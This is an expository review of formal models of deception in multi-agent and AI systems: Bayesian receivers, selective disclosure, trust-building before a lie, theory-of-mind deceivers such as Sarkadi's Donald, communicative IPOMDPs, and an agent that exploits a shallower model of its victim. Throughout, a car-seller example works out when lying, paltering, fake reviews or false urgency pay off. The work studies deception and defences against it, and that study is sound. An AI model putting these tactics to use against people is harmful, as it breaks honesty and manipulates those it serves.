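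The requirement of a hidden aim excludes irony, because an ironic speaker wants the listener to notice that the words are not meant literally. The requirement of relevance excludes trivial falsehoods. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who ate a hot dog tells the cashier it was a hamburger, which is not deception if the two cost the same.

Poggi and colleagues list six ways to deceive: omission, concealment, falsification, masking, negation and false confirmation. The seller of a car with a bad gearbox could use all of them:

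- say nothing about the gearbox (omission)
- wipe up the leaking oil before the buyer arrives (concealment)
- claim to have fitted a new gearbox last year (falsification)
- blame the noise on a loose exhaust (masking)
- answer "no" when the buyer asks about gearbox trouble (negation)
- agree when the buyer remarks that the gears feel smooth (false confirmation)

A measure of impact that only compares beliefs before and after a message misses deception by omission. If the seller keeps quiet about the fault, the buyer's belief that the gearbox is good stays at 0.6, so the impact is zero. Yet that belief would have dropped to 0 if the seller had mentioned the fault. To count the omission as deception, the model has to compare the buyer's belief with what it would have been after an honest report. The measure also gives false confirmation almost no impact. If the buyer is already nearly sure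 that the gearbox is good, the seller's agreement barely changes that belief, but it may stop the buyer from checking.

The form of deception also determines how the receiver should respond. In an example from *Reasoning About Deceit*, a car salesman makes a statement about the wheels. If the statement is a lie, the buyer should not believe it. But the wheels may be fine, and the salesman may be "paltering" (deceiving with a truth) to draw attention away from other problems. The buyer can then safely believe the statement, but checking it would not reveal the deception, so the buyer should ask about the rest of the car.

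### The receiver's criteria for believing

A message with a large potential impact is useless if the receiver rejects it. De Rosis and colleagues therefore have the sender consider the receiver's criteria for believing, including "content plausibility", "source informativity" and "information safety". They name these criteria in the abstract without defining them, so the interpretations below follow the ordinary meaning of the words and may differ from the paper's definitions.

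Plausibility is presumably how well a claim fits what the receiver already believes. It limits how far a sender can exaggerate. Suppose the seller says that the manufacturer rebuilt the entire car last month. A rebuilt car would certainly be sound, but the buyer gives the rebuild a prior probability of only 0.02. If trust is again 0.9 and a dishonest seller would make the claim whether or not it was true, the buyer who hears it gives a probability of 0.17 that the car was rebuilt and 0.66 that it is sound. The more modest claim "it is sound" would have raised the probability that the car is sound to 0.94. As with the flooded car, the implausible claim also lowers trust, here to 0.15.

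Informativity probably concerns how much the source can know. A seller who has owned the car for ten years should know its faults, while a dealer who bought it last week may not. Suppose the buyer thinks there is only an even chance that the seller knows the car's condition, and that a seller who does not know will call it sound anyway. The probability that the seller of a faulty car says "sound" then rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the message raises the buyer's belief that the car is sound only to 0.73, no better than the genuine service stamp does. A sender who seems badly informed therefore has little to gain from a direct lie, and may do better to point to evidence that does not depend on what the sender knows.

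Safety could mean what the receiver stands to lose by accepting false information. Suppose a sound car is worth £1,000 more to the buyer than its price, while buying a faulty one would cost the buyer £2,000. Buying is worthwhile if the probability that the car is sound is above two thirds. If a faulty car would cost £3,000, the probability must be above 0.75. The larger loss does not change the buyer's estimate of the probability, but it raises the probability needed to justify buying. Safety could also mean the sender's risk that the receiver will discover the deception. In either sense, it affects whether the seller should lie.

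### Mouth of Truth and Turing's game

The simulator has the same name as a marble mask in Rome that, according to legend, bites off the hands of liars. De Rosis and colleagues applied their model to a simplified version of the Imitation Game, which Alan Turing described in 1950. In the original, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

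The game suits a model of deception because one player's task is to create a false belief, and the interrogator's final choice shows whether that player has succeeded. It also gives the deceiver a reason to talk about facts related to the one he is hiding. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks about the player's hair length, and the man replies that his longest strands are about nine inches. Suppose the interrogator thinks that 80 percent of women and 10 percent of men have hair of that length. If the interrogator takes the answer as true, the probability that the player is a woman rises from 0.5 to 0.89. But an interrogator who expects the man to answer as a woman would, because he is trying to pass as one, should stay at 0.5.

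The paper ends with an evaluation study. De Rosis and colleagues report in the abstract that the study let them validate their method and led them to revise part of it. They do not say there who took part, what the results were or which part they changed, so the abstract is not enough to judge how closely the simulator's choices resemble those of human deceivers.

### When a misleading truth beats a lie

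In an illustration that is not from the 2003 paper, the seller of a faulty car with a genuine service stamp can either say "it is sound" or only show the stamp. The buyer's probability that the car is sound is 0.94 after the lie and 0.73 after seeing the stamp, so the lie has more impact if it succeeds. But if the buyer discovers the lie, that probability falls to 0.

Let *e* be the probability that the buyer exposes the lie. The seller should prefer the stamp, if the aim is to make the buyer's belief as high as possible on average, when

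0.9375 × (1 − *e*) < 0.73

which is true when *e* is above about 0.22. A seller who thinks there is a one in four chance of exposure should therefore show the stamp and say nothing about the car's condition.

If the car has no stamp, the seller could forge one, which is also a lie, but about a connected fact. A buyer who discovers the forgery learns that the car has no genuine stamp, which is true of 60 of the 600 sound cars and 200 of the 400 faulty ones. If dishonest sellers are as likely to forge a stamp for a sound car as for a faulty one, the buyer's belief that the car is sound falls to 60/260, or 0.23. The table gives the buyer's average belief for each strategy, assuming buyers accept any stamp unless they discover it is forged.

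| Probability of exposing a lie | "It is sound" | Forged stamp | Genuine stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

If the forged stamp and the direct lie are equally likely to be exposed, the forged stamp is a better choice than the lie only when that probability is above about 47 percent. Forgery makes sense at lower probabilities if it is harder to detect than the direct lie.

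The 22 percent threshold applies to exposure caused by the lie. For example, the lie might prompt the buyer to look for and find an old message in which the seller complained about the gearbox. If a mechanic will inspect the car whatever the seller says, the fault may be discovered under either strategy. Finding it reduces belief to 0 after the stamp as well as after the lie, so the inspection lowers both averages by the same factor and leaves the threshold at 22 percent.

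But a seller usually wants a sale, and the buyer's average belief may not predict one well. If the buyer will pay at any probability above two thirds, the stamp is enough. The lie would produce the same sale with an added risk of exposure, so the seller should show the stamp even if that risk is only 1 percent. If the buyer needs a probability above 0.75, the stamp is not enough, and a seller who cares only about the sale should lie even if exposure is likely. A small increase in what the buyer stands to lose can therefore lead a seller who would have misled with the truth to lie instead, although the impact of each message stays the same.

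A fine, a damaged reputation or a dislike of lying, by contrast, makes the lie less attractive. The experiment in *Deceptive Communication* gave senders private information and a reason to mislead receivers about it. Senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. The study's theoretical model explains such choices by assuming that some messages are psychologically harder to send than others. If the seller dislikes lying as much as a drop of 0.1 in the buyer's belief, the seller should switch to the stamp when the risk of exposure exceeds 11 percent. If the dislike is equivalent to a drop of more than 0.21, the seller should choose the stamp even if nobody could expose the lie.

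These results depend on the buyer treating the stamp as a fact about the car and ignoring the seller's decision to show it. The figure of 0.73 is the share of stamped cars that are sound. But the same buyer assumed earlier that anyone selling a sound car would call it sound. On that assumption, a seller who shows a stamp but avoids saying that the car is sound reveals that it is faulty, and the buyer's belief that the car is sound should fall to 0. The misleading truth works only if the buyer does not notice the omission or can think of an innocent reason for it.

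## How a deceiver exploits the receiver's way of updating

### Showing only the favourable evidence

A misleading truth is easier to find when the seller has a lot of evidence to choose from. Suppose a sound car passes each of three independent tests with probability 0.9, and a faulty car passes each with probability 0.5. This car fails one test, and the seller reports only the two passes. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A buyer who believes these were the only tests raises the odds that the car is sound from 1.5 to 4.86, and the probability from 0.6 to 0.83.

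If the buyer knows that there were three tests and that this seller reports every pass and hides every failure, the buyer can infer that the third test was a failure. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so the odds fall to 0.97 and the probability to 0.49.

The naive buyer still follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a receiver's "naive belief" as the belief the receiver would hold if the sender had disclosed the outcome of every experiment. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that a receiver who averages the evidence on display acts exactly like a Bayesian who thinks the choice of what to display is unrelated to the facts or to what the evidence shows. Such a receiver may study every displayed item carefully and still be wrong, because the error concerns the missing items.

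The buyer may not know how many tests the seller ran, so what they conclude from a report of two passes depends on how many tests they assume there were.

| What the buyer assumes | Probability that the car is sound |
|---|---|
| The seller ran two tests and reported both | 0.83 |
| The seller ran two or three tests, with equal probability, and hides failures | 0.72 |
| The seller kept testing until the car had passed twice | 0.60 |
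| The seller ran three tests and hides failures | 0.49 |

In the third row, the report is no evidence, because any seller who keeps testing can eventually produce it. A faulty car needs only four tests on average to pass twice.

The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives a starker example. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and each bias is equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter would have reported those three flips however they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 0.06.

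With enough evidence to choose from, a sender can support almost any conclusion. Even a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time gives about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a sender could report only those. An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes a "clever arguer" who can say only true things but chooses which ones to say. Each statement is valid evidence, but a Bayesian listener should also use the fact that the arguer chose it, which a naive update leaves out.

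The sender can also hide the fact that the evidence was selected. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender's best strategy is roughly to claim a state that may be better than the true one, then show a large enough set of results in the proportions that state would produce. Suppose the seller of a faulty car has run 20 tests, with ten passes and ten failures. Sound cars fail one test in ten, so the seller shows nine passes and one failure. A naive buyer takes these for the full record and puts the probability that the car is sound at 0.98, whereas all 20 results would have brought it close to 0. Including the failure helps make the record look complete. The strategy is harder to use when tests are better at detecting faults. If a faulty car passed only one test in a hundred, the seller would need about 900 tests to collect nine passes.

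A buyer who allows for selection may become less confident after hearing something favourable, as in the fall from 0.6 to 0.49. If the best thing a seller can say about a car is that the floor mats are new, the buyer has reason to worry about the engine. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* models a listener who treats arguments as points drawn from a bell curve and tries to estimate its average. A point below the current estimate normally pulls the estimate down, but it can push the estimate up if the listener thinks the speaker has withheld some points. This could explain part of the "backfire effect", in which an argument against a belief strengthens the belief.

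The essay *Algorithms of Deception!* uses short computer programs to show how a sender can distort a receiver's estimates. A program called the Audience estimates how often each of four outcomes occurs by counting reports from a second program. The true frequency of outcome 4 is 6.25 percent. If the second program reports every 4 but only a fifth of the other outcomes, the Audience's estimate for outcome 4 rises to 25 percent. The sender can also distort the estimate without leaving anything out. If it reports every outcome but labels both 1 and 4 as "1 or 4", the Audience divides those reports equally between the two and estimates the frequency of outcome 4 at 28 percent.

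Anyone who knew the omission rate could recover the true frequencies by multiplying the other counts by five. The merged label is harder to correct for, because a reader of the reports can no longer tell a 1 from a 4. A seller does something similar by listing oil changes and a gearbox replacement together as "workshop visits".

Selective reporting doesn't mislead a receiver who knows the selection rule, so *Heads I Win* recommends that people who must filter their reports disclose how they do it. Comparing several reporters also helps if only a few are biased, because the biased reports will differ from the rest, but it fails when all the reporters omit the same things. The essay gives the example of a city that punishes residents who report too many facts favouring a rival party, so even well-meaning people omit facts of that kind. A car buyer can ask the garage for a complete list of tests.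 Without one, the buyer has to estimate how probable the seller's report would be if the car were faulty, taking into account the probability that the seller would hide a failed test.

### Counting one source as several

Suppose the buyer hears the seller say "sound" and then finds an online review in which a mechanic says the same. The buyer thinks each would call a faulty car sound with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The buyer's odds that the car is sound rise from 1.5 to 15 and then to 150, a probability of 0.993. But if the seller wrote the review, it only repeats the seller's message, and the odds should have stayed at 15.

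Raising the probability from 0.94 to 0.99 can change what the buyer does. Say an inspection costs £100 and finds every fault, and buying a faulty car costs £2,000. At odds of 15 to 1, the inspection prevents an expected loss of £125 and is worth paying for. When the fake review raises the odds to 150 to 1, the inspection appears to prevent a loss of only £13, so the buyer skips the one check that would have exposed the lie.

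The buyer can correct for this without being sure that the two sources are linked. Let *c* be the probability that the seller controls the review. If the car is faulty and the seller has already lied, a favourable review has probability *c* + 0.1(1 − *c*). If the car is sound, its probability is 1. Its likelihood ratio is therefore

1 / [*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)]

When *c* is 0.1, the ratio is 5.3 instead of 10, and the odds reach only 79. When *c* is 0.5, the odds reach only 27. If there is a probability *c* that the seller controls all the further reviews, they cannot multiply the odds by more than 1/*c*, however many there are. With *c* at 0.5, a hundred favourable reviews leave the odds below 30, because one seller with a hundred accounts would produce the same reviews.

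Military deceivers use several channels for this reason. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) cites Operation Fortitude, which misled the German command about where the Allies would land in June 1944. The Allies built dummy landing craft, sent fake radio messages, printed maps with false locations and leaked reports through diplomats and double agents. The channels seemed to confirm one another, although the Allies controlled them all.

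*Inside Deception* is a short abstract about a workshop with participants from fields including cybersecurity, marketing and psychology. Its authors want to build software that warns people when someone may be deceiving them. The software would imitate a fallible human observer, so it needs a model of how people make mistakes. Of 21 factors that help deceivers, five appeared mainly to conceal the truth, six to create false beliefs and ten to trigger hasty action. The participants chose to formalize two: repetition through several channels, and urgency or scarcity.

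In one proposal for modelling repetition, belief in a claim grows logarithmically with the number of times one source repeats it, and is multiplied for each additional source that confirms it. The logarithm comes from research on the "illusory truth effect", in which a claim seems truer when people hear it again. The second hearing adds the most, and later ones add less. Multiplication resembles what the naive buyer does with the review, and it combines evidence correctly only if the sources are independent. Both rules can help predict what a person will believe, but the software would need a different rule to decide what is true.

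The formula that Masters and colleagues give for the combined effect fits this proposal poorly. In words, it is

(variance of the message times ÷ total period) × (number of messages)² × number of channels

If the timing terms stay the same, doubling the number of messages quadruples the formula's result, whereas under a logarithmic rule each extra message would add less than the one before. Spreading the same pattern of messages over twice the period doubles the result, however long the period already is. But the spacing research cited in the paper found no gain when more than 16 other items came between repetitions. The paper reports no experiment comparing the formula with people's behaviour.

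Repetition can be evidence if the source had a chance to withdraw the claim. Suppose an honest newspaper withdraws half of its false stories within a week and none of its true ones. If it repeats a story after a week, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the story being true. A seller who runs several accounts has no such reason to withdraw a false claim, so the buyer learns nothing when the claim stays up.

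Checking whether two sources are independent takes time, and a seller can use urgency to take that time away. For time pressure, Masters and colleagues adopt a formula that gave the best fit in an earlier study of 197 people:

time pressure = *J* × (time required − time available) / time required

*J* converts the fraction to the scale on which people rate the pressure. If the buyer needs three days to arrange an inspection and the seller says that someone else is coming for the car in six hours, the fraction is 0.92. The other customer need not exist, because the pressure depends on how much time the buyer thinks is left. Masters and colleagues use the same formula for scarcity, replacing time with quantities of goods.

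A deadline of this kind may leave the buyer's belief about the car unchanged. It works by making the buyer act on that belief before checking it. The buyer should also treat the deadline as a claim from the seller, with its own likelihood ratio. If sellers of faulty cars invent rival customers more often than sellers of sound cars do, hearing about a rival should make the buyer less confident that the car is sound.

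### Earning trust with small truths

A sender can also prepare for a lie by telling the truth for a while. Suppose the buyer's trust in a new seller is 0.5, and the buyer thinks that honest sellers always tell the truth and dishonest sellers tell it half the time. The seller makes five true statements that are easy to check, about such things as the age of the tyres and a broken radio. Under the buyer's assumptions, an honest seller would do this with probability 1 and a dishonest seller with probability 1/32. The odds that the seller is honest therefore rise from 1 to 32, and trust rises to 0.97. Once the buyer's trust is this high, the seller falsely says that the car is sound.

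| Checked truths before the lie | Trust | Likelihood ratio of "sound" | Probability that the car is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 65 | 0.99 |

The five truths increase the impact of the lie from 0.22 to 0.39. For a claim that starts at 0.5, the posterior would be 0.75 without them and 0.98 with them. If the buyer wants to be 90 percent sure before paying, two truths are enough.

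The buyer assumed that a liar lies at the same rate about everything. A strategic liar tells the truth about whatever the buyer can easily check, and lies about the gearbox. If all dishonest sellers do this, they are as certain to pass the five checks as honest sellers, so passing is no evidence of honesty and trust should stay at 0.5. The message "sound" then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the correct posterior is 0.75. Buyers with a posterior of 0.99 expect about one car in a hundred to be faulty, but the actual rate is one in four.

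Allowing for even a few strategic liars makes a large difference. Suppose the buyer thinks that one dishonest seller in five is strategic and the rest lie at random. The checks soon rule out most of the random liars but none of the strategic ones, so trust can never rise above 0.83, however many small truths the seller tells. After five small truths, the lie raises the buyer's probability that the car is sound to 0.90 instead of 0.99.

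Counting honest statements and lies works better in the reputation game of Enßlin and colleagues, because each agent there lies at random, with its own fixed probability. No agent saves its lies for when they would gain the most. Liars instead gain credibility by estimating a victim's belief and sending back a slightly altered version, which is less likely to arouse suspicion. Some agents also seek out those with the highest reputations to talk to.

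A seller's record is good evidence about a new claim only if the seller had a similar reason to lie before. Admitting that a car's radio is broken costs the seller little, while admitting that the gearbox is failing may lose the sale. The buyer learns more from one true statement that cost the seller money and that the seller didn't expect anyone to check than from five that were easy to verify.

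### Accepting a message in full

The buyers in these examples at least allow for the possibility that a message is false. Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2024), in *Attention to Entropic Communication*, study a receiver who does not. The sender, Alice, names a quantity and tells the receiver, Bob, what its average is according to her beliefs. Bob trusts her fully and updates by the maximum entropy principle. Of all the sets of probabilities that give the quantity this average, he adopts the one closest to his old beliefs, as measured by relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The result is

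new probability of *s* ∝ old probability of *s* × exp(μ*f*(*s*))

Here *f*(*s*) is the value of the quantity in situation *s*, and Bob sets μ so that the average matches Alice's figure.

For example, two buyers have different beliefs about how much a car will cost to repair. The seller tells both that the average bill is £200.

| Repair bill | First buyer, before | First buyer, after | Second buyer, before | Second buyer, after |
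|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| £1,000 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| £3,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average | £600 | £200 | £1,800 | £200 |

The buyers started far apart and end with almost the same beliefs. The maximum-entropy rule has a similar effect if the seller says that a car is sound with probability 0.95. A buyer who starts at 0.6 and one who starts at 0.05 because of a flood both move to 0.95. To get there under Bayes' rule, the first would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 and the second a ratio of 361. A maximum-entropy receiver gives the seller's statement whichever weight is required.

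This makes it easy to plan a lie. Bob chooses the action he expects to be best for him, where he expects to gain nothing from a small adjustment in either direction. Alice picks the action she wants him to take and tells him that the average gain from a small adjustment to it is zero. He accepts this average and takes the action. She needs to know what he wants, but not what he believed before. Suppose a buyer always offers £500 less than a car's expected value. A seller who wants £9,000 says that the car is worth £9,500 on average, and gets the offer whether the buyer previously expected £6,000 or £8,000.

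The prior still matters in one respect, because the rule multiplies old probabilities and so cannot raise a probability of zero. A buyer who is certain that the car is worth no more than £9,000 cannot arrive at an average of £9,500.

Bob could protect himself by updating his beliefs about the claim and Alice's honesty together, as the car buyer did. His prior would once again limit how far the message could shift his beliefs.

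Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank think that lying would harm Alice more than it helps her in the long run, because Bob may discover it and ignore or punish her. They therefore also study an honest Alice whose interests differ from Bob's but who can still choose what to talk about. In their example, the situation is a point on a plane. Bob expects it to be at (0, 0), while Alice, who knows more, expects (1, 0). Bob wants his action to match the situation, but Alice wants it to match the situation rotated around the origin by some angle, which measures how far their interests diverge.

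If Alice can report the average along only one direction, she does best to turn that direction by half the angle. When their interests agree, she says that the first coordinate averages 1, and Bob acts at (1, 0). When the angle is 90 degrees, she says that the two coordinates add up to 1 on average. This is true, but Bob concludes that the situation is probably near (½, ½) and acts there, halfway between his best point and hers. When their interests are opposed, she says only that the second coordinate averages 0, which he already believed.

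In this calculation, the honest Alice, unlike the lying Alice, has to know what Bob believed beforehand, because the effect of a partial truth depends on how he fills in what she leaves out.

### What the message reveals about the sender's aims

A message meant to produce a particular action also gives information about that action. The buyer who always offers £500 below the expected value can work out that a seller who claims £9,500 wants an offer of £9,000. Even if Bob is sure that Alice is lying, he can learn from her message what she wants him to believe. Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank point out that he could then choose actions that hurt her, and to some extent himself, to teach her to be honest.

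An honest but selective sender's interests are harder to infer, and Bob needs several rounds to do it. In the 90-degree example, he would find that Alice's advice typically turns his actions 45 degrees away from what would have been best for him. Her best topic turns them by half the angle between her interests and his, so he could double the 45 degrees to estimate that angle. He might instead conclude that she is incompetent, because a consistent error in her knowledge would produce the same pattern.

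In *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, Li and Santos (2012) try to infer the sender's aim from a whole set of claims. They assume that a deceiver reasons backwards, entering the desired conclusion into a belief network as if it were true and finding which claims would then be likely. In the earlier network example, the seller of a faulty car would suppose that the car is sound, infer that it probably has a service stamp and that the local garage probably knows it well, and make both claims whether or not they were true.

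They tested the idea on a simulated plaintiff, based on a Hong Kong television drama, who falsely accuses a man of rape. They identified seven claims that did not fit the beliefs they would expect her to have, and could predict six of them from her goal and the accepted evidence. When they added random errors to a story instead, they could predict none of the three claims that did not fit. The simulated plaintiff also failed to alter some details that an honest accuser would have described differently, such as whether the man was new to the party where she said he had drugged her. These details were only weakly linked to the rest of her story.

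The result is weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. Li and Santos used only one invented case, and they created its deceptive story by reasoning backwards from the conclusion, then looked for signs of backward reasoning. A seller who sincerely believes that a car is sound will also make claims that support that conclusion. To tell a deceptive seller from a sincere one, Li and Santos compare the seller's claims with a record of earlier honest statements, which a buyer meeting a seller for the first time does not have.

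## Planning a deceptive message with a model of the other agent's mind

In Mouth of Truth, the sender assumes that the receiver reasons the way the sender does. Later models instead give the sender a theory of mind, a separate model of what the receiver believes, wants and will infer.

### Donald and Ivan

In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) give such a model to a deceiver called Donald, who has to answer an interrogator called Ivan. In one example, Donald is a car dealer who wants to sell Ivan a BMW that Donald believes is unsafe. Ivan asks whether the car is safe, and Donald knows that Ivan follows the rule "if a car is safe, buy it".

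Donald first imagines answering "it is safe". He adds this statement to his model of Ivan's beliefs, assuming Ivan believes what he hears. Together with Ivan's rule, the statement implies that Ivan should buy the car, which is what Donald wants. Donald then imagines answering "it is not safe", which would not lead to a purchase. Only the first answer would achieve his aim, so he considers whether to risk it.

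To decide, he estimates his chance of success:

estimated success = access to Ivan's trust × confidence in the model of Ivan

The first factor combines how much Ivan trusts Donald with how well Donald can read that trust. If this factor is 0.8 and Donald's confidence in his model is 0.9, the estimate is their product, 0.72. At that estimate, a "reckless" deceiver, who needs at least 0.25, lies, while a "cautious" one, who needs 0.75, tells the truth. In the BMW example, Ivan's trust, Donald's skill at reading it and Donald's confidence are all 0.8, so the estimate is 0.51. Donald is reckless, so he lies, and Ivan decides to buy the car.

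Sarkadi and colleagues choose the two thresholds without deriving them, but they could be derived from the stakes. If a successful lie gains Donald *G* compared with telling the truth, and a failed one loses him *L*, lying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). A threshold of 0.25 suits a dealer whose possible gain is three times his possible loss, and 0.75 suits one for whom that ratio is reversed.

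The estimate is harder to justify. Sarkadi and colleagues supply the values for trust, skill and confidence as inputs and don't explain how an agent would work them out. Multiplying the two factors also treats them as independent, although a dealer who knows Ivan well is likely to be right about both his trust and his reasoning. If the factors are the probabilities that Donald is right about each of these, the probability that he is right about both could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8 in the first example, and at 0.8 the cautious deceiver should lie too.

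Donald's lie can work even if he is wrong about Ivan. Ivan accepts an answer if his trust reaches his threshold, which is 0.25 if he is "credulous" and 0.75 if he is "sceptical". The Ivan who buys the BMW is sceptical, but his trust is 0.8, so the lie was certain to succeed, although Donald had estimated its chance of success at 0.51.

If Ivan's trust is below his threshold, he believes the opposite of what Donald tells him. Bayes' rule never supports this when trust is above 0.5, but the sceptical Ivan does so even at a trust of 0.7, when he thinks Donald is probably honest.

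This rule produces what Sarkadi and colleagues call "unintended deception", the result they find most interesting. Suppose a cautious Donald meets a sceptical Ivan, whose trust is 0.4. Donald estimates his chance of success at 0.26, so he truthfully says the car is unsafe. Ivan takes this for a lie, concludes the car is safe and buys it. Sarkadi and colleagues infer that scepticism can help deceivers. But a sceptic who followed Bayes' rule would avoid this mistake. A dishonest dealer has no reason to call a safe car unsafe, so Donald's answer is strong evidence of a fault, however little Ivan trusts him.

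If Donald knew that Ivan believes the opposite of his answers, he could deceive Ivan on purpose by telling the truth. Donald cannot plan this, because in his simulation Ivan believes every answer. Sarkadi and colleagues note that such a plan would require a deeper theory of mind, in which Donald also models what Ivan thinks of him.

### Messages as steps in a longer plan

Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, gives agents these deeper models and derives a receiver's trust from the sender's interests. He starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the state of the world directly. A POMDP lists the possible states, actions and observations. It also gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action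 in each state. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

In an *interactive* POMDP, the agent also has beliefs about the beliefs, preferences and abilities of other agents. A buyer at level 0 has beliefs only about the car. A seller at level 1 has beliefs about the car and about what a level-0 buyer believes. A buyer at level 2 has beliefs about that seller, including what the seller thinks the buyer believes. Each agent models others only at levels below its own, so the chain of beliefs about beliefs always ends.

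Gmytrasiewicz's *communicative* interactive POMDPs add messages. When a message arrives, the receiver considers each possible state of the world together with each observation the sender might have made there. For each combination, the new probability is proportional to

prior × probability of the observation in that state × probability of the message given what the sender then believes

The second factor represents how well informed the sender is, and the third represents how sincere it is. A message changes the receiver's beliefs but not the car, so after sending one, the sender simulates the receiver's update and revises its own model of the receiver.

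The receiver works out the third factor by imagining itself in the sender's place. It assumes that the sender chooses each message with a probability proportional to exp(λ × the message's value to the sender). If λ is 0, the sender chooses at random, and the larger λ is, the more reliably the sender chooses the best message. The car buyer put the probability of a lie about a faulty car at 0.1. If λ is 1, this means that lying is worth 2.2 units less to the seller than admitting the fault. If the profit from lying rises by 2.2 units, the two messages are worth the same and the probability of a lie rises to 0.5. Assuming that sellers of sound cars still always call them sound, the buyer's posterior after "sound" falls from 0.94 to 0.75. Sarkadi and colleagues' Ivan cannot make this adjustment, because his trust is a fixed input.

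The sender values a message by what it leads to:

value of a message = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the beliefs that follow

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a belief comes from the actions it leads to. In one of Gmytrasiewicz's examples, Joe tells a friend that it is 45°F outside when it is 60°F, and the friend goes out in a warm coat. Joe enjoys the prank, but the friend may retaliate and never believe him again. If the friend knows that Joe has considered these consequences, the friend has some reason to trust him.

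A car seller can do the same calculation. Suppose the seller makes £500 by lying about a faulty car and £100 by admitting the fault. The buyer will come back next year for another car, worth £600 to the seller, unless they discover a lie. If the seller lies, the buyer has a 0.8 probability of discovering it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, lying is worth 500 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 600, or £608, and honesty is worth 100 + 0.9 × 600, or £640, so the seller does better by admitting the fault. If the buyer is about to move abroad, there will be no second sale, and lying is worth more, at £500 against £100.

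Gmytrasiewicz analyzes a game in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. When an agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.6 and from the other side with probability 0.4. The agents do best if they both open the door with the gold, so neither has a reason to lie. An agent that listens alone becomes 94 percent sure that the tiger is on the left after seven growls, all from the left. If the agents also tell each other what they believe, and both hear only growls from the left, each becomes that sure after four growls and three messages.

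These agents do not count the same evidence twice. After the first exchange, each gives the left door a probability of 0.77, based on two growls it heard itself and one the other agent heard. When the second agent reports its 0.77, the first recognizes that its own earlier message contributed to this figure and counts only the second agent's latest growl as new. That growl and another the first agent hears itself raise its belief to 0.88. If it had treated the 0.77 as independent evidence, it would have reached 0.94 too early.

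Gmytrasiewicz also considers an agent that suspects the other of being an enemy, but leaves the full analysis to later work. For a simple version, suppose the first agent has heard two growls from the left and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the other is an enemy who always reports the opposite of what it heard. If the other reports a growl from the left, the first agent's belief rises from 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.77 if it trusted the other completely. If the other reports a growl from the right, the probability that it is an enemy rises only to 0.23, because honest agents often mishear which side the growl came from. With observations this unreliable, an enemy can tell many lies before the first agent can be confident that it is an enemy. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) returned to sincerity and deception in *Telling Friend from Foe*.

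The agent at the bottom of the chain has no model of the sender but still needs a way to respond to messages. In the 2020 paper, it takes a weighted average of its old belief and the message. A buyer who starts with a 0.6 probability that the car is sound, hears that it certainly is, and gives both equal weight ends at 0.8. Gmytrasiewicz acknowledges that this rule is not Bayesian. The rule matters even to agents far above the bottom level, because their predictions about one another depend on how the simplest agent would react.

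In *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023) have the bottom-level agent learn from experience instead. It estimates the sender's reporting rule by counting how often each message arrives in each state of the world, without modeling why the sender follows that rule. A buyer who has heard "sound" about many cars that turned out to be faulty would learn to ignore the word. But an agent that only counts can't anticipate that a sender will build up trust before lying.

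### How many levels a deceiver needs

A deceiver that reasons one level deeper than its victim can exploit the way the victim reasons. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ℵ-IPOMDP* with a 12-round game. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender either seeks its own profit or makes offers at random. It rejects low offers to get better ones if it thinks the sender seeks profit, but accepts any offer if it thinks the sender is random, because rejecting one offer would not influence the next.

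A sender that can simulate this receiver starts with a fairly high offer. A profit-seeking sender would be very unlikely to make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. In the simulations, the deceiver kept on average 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

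The receiver follows Bayes' rule, but it only compares the types of sender it has thought of. A random sender remains the most probable of these even when it fits the offers badly. With 11 possible offers from 0 to 1, the probability that a random sender makes eleven offers in a row of 0.1 or less is below one in a hundred million. The receiver cannot add the true type to its list, because it would then have to model an agent that already contains a model of the receiver. Alon and colleagues instead let it check whether the sender's behaviour is typical of any type it knows. If not, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a policy meant to deter exploitation. In their simulations this led to more equal outcomes, although the receiver never worked out how the deception worked.

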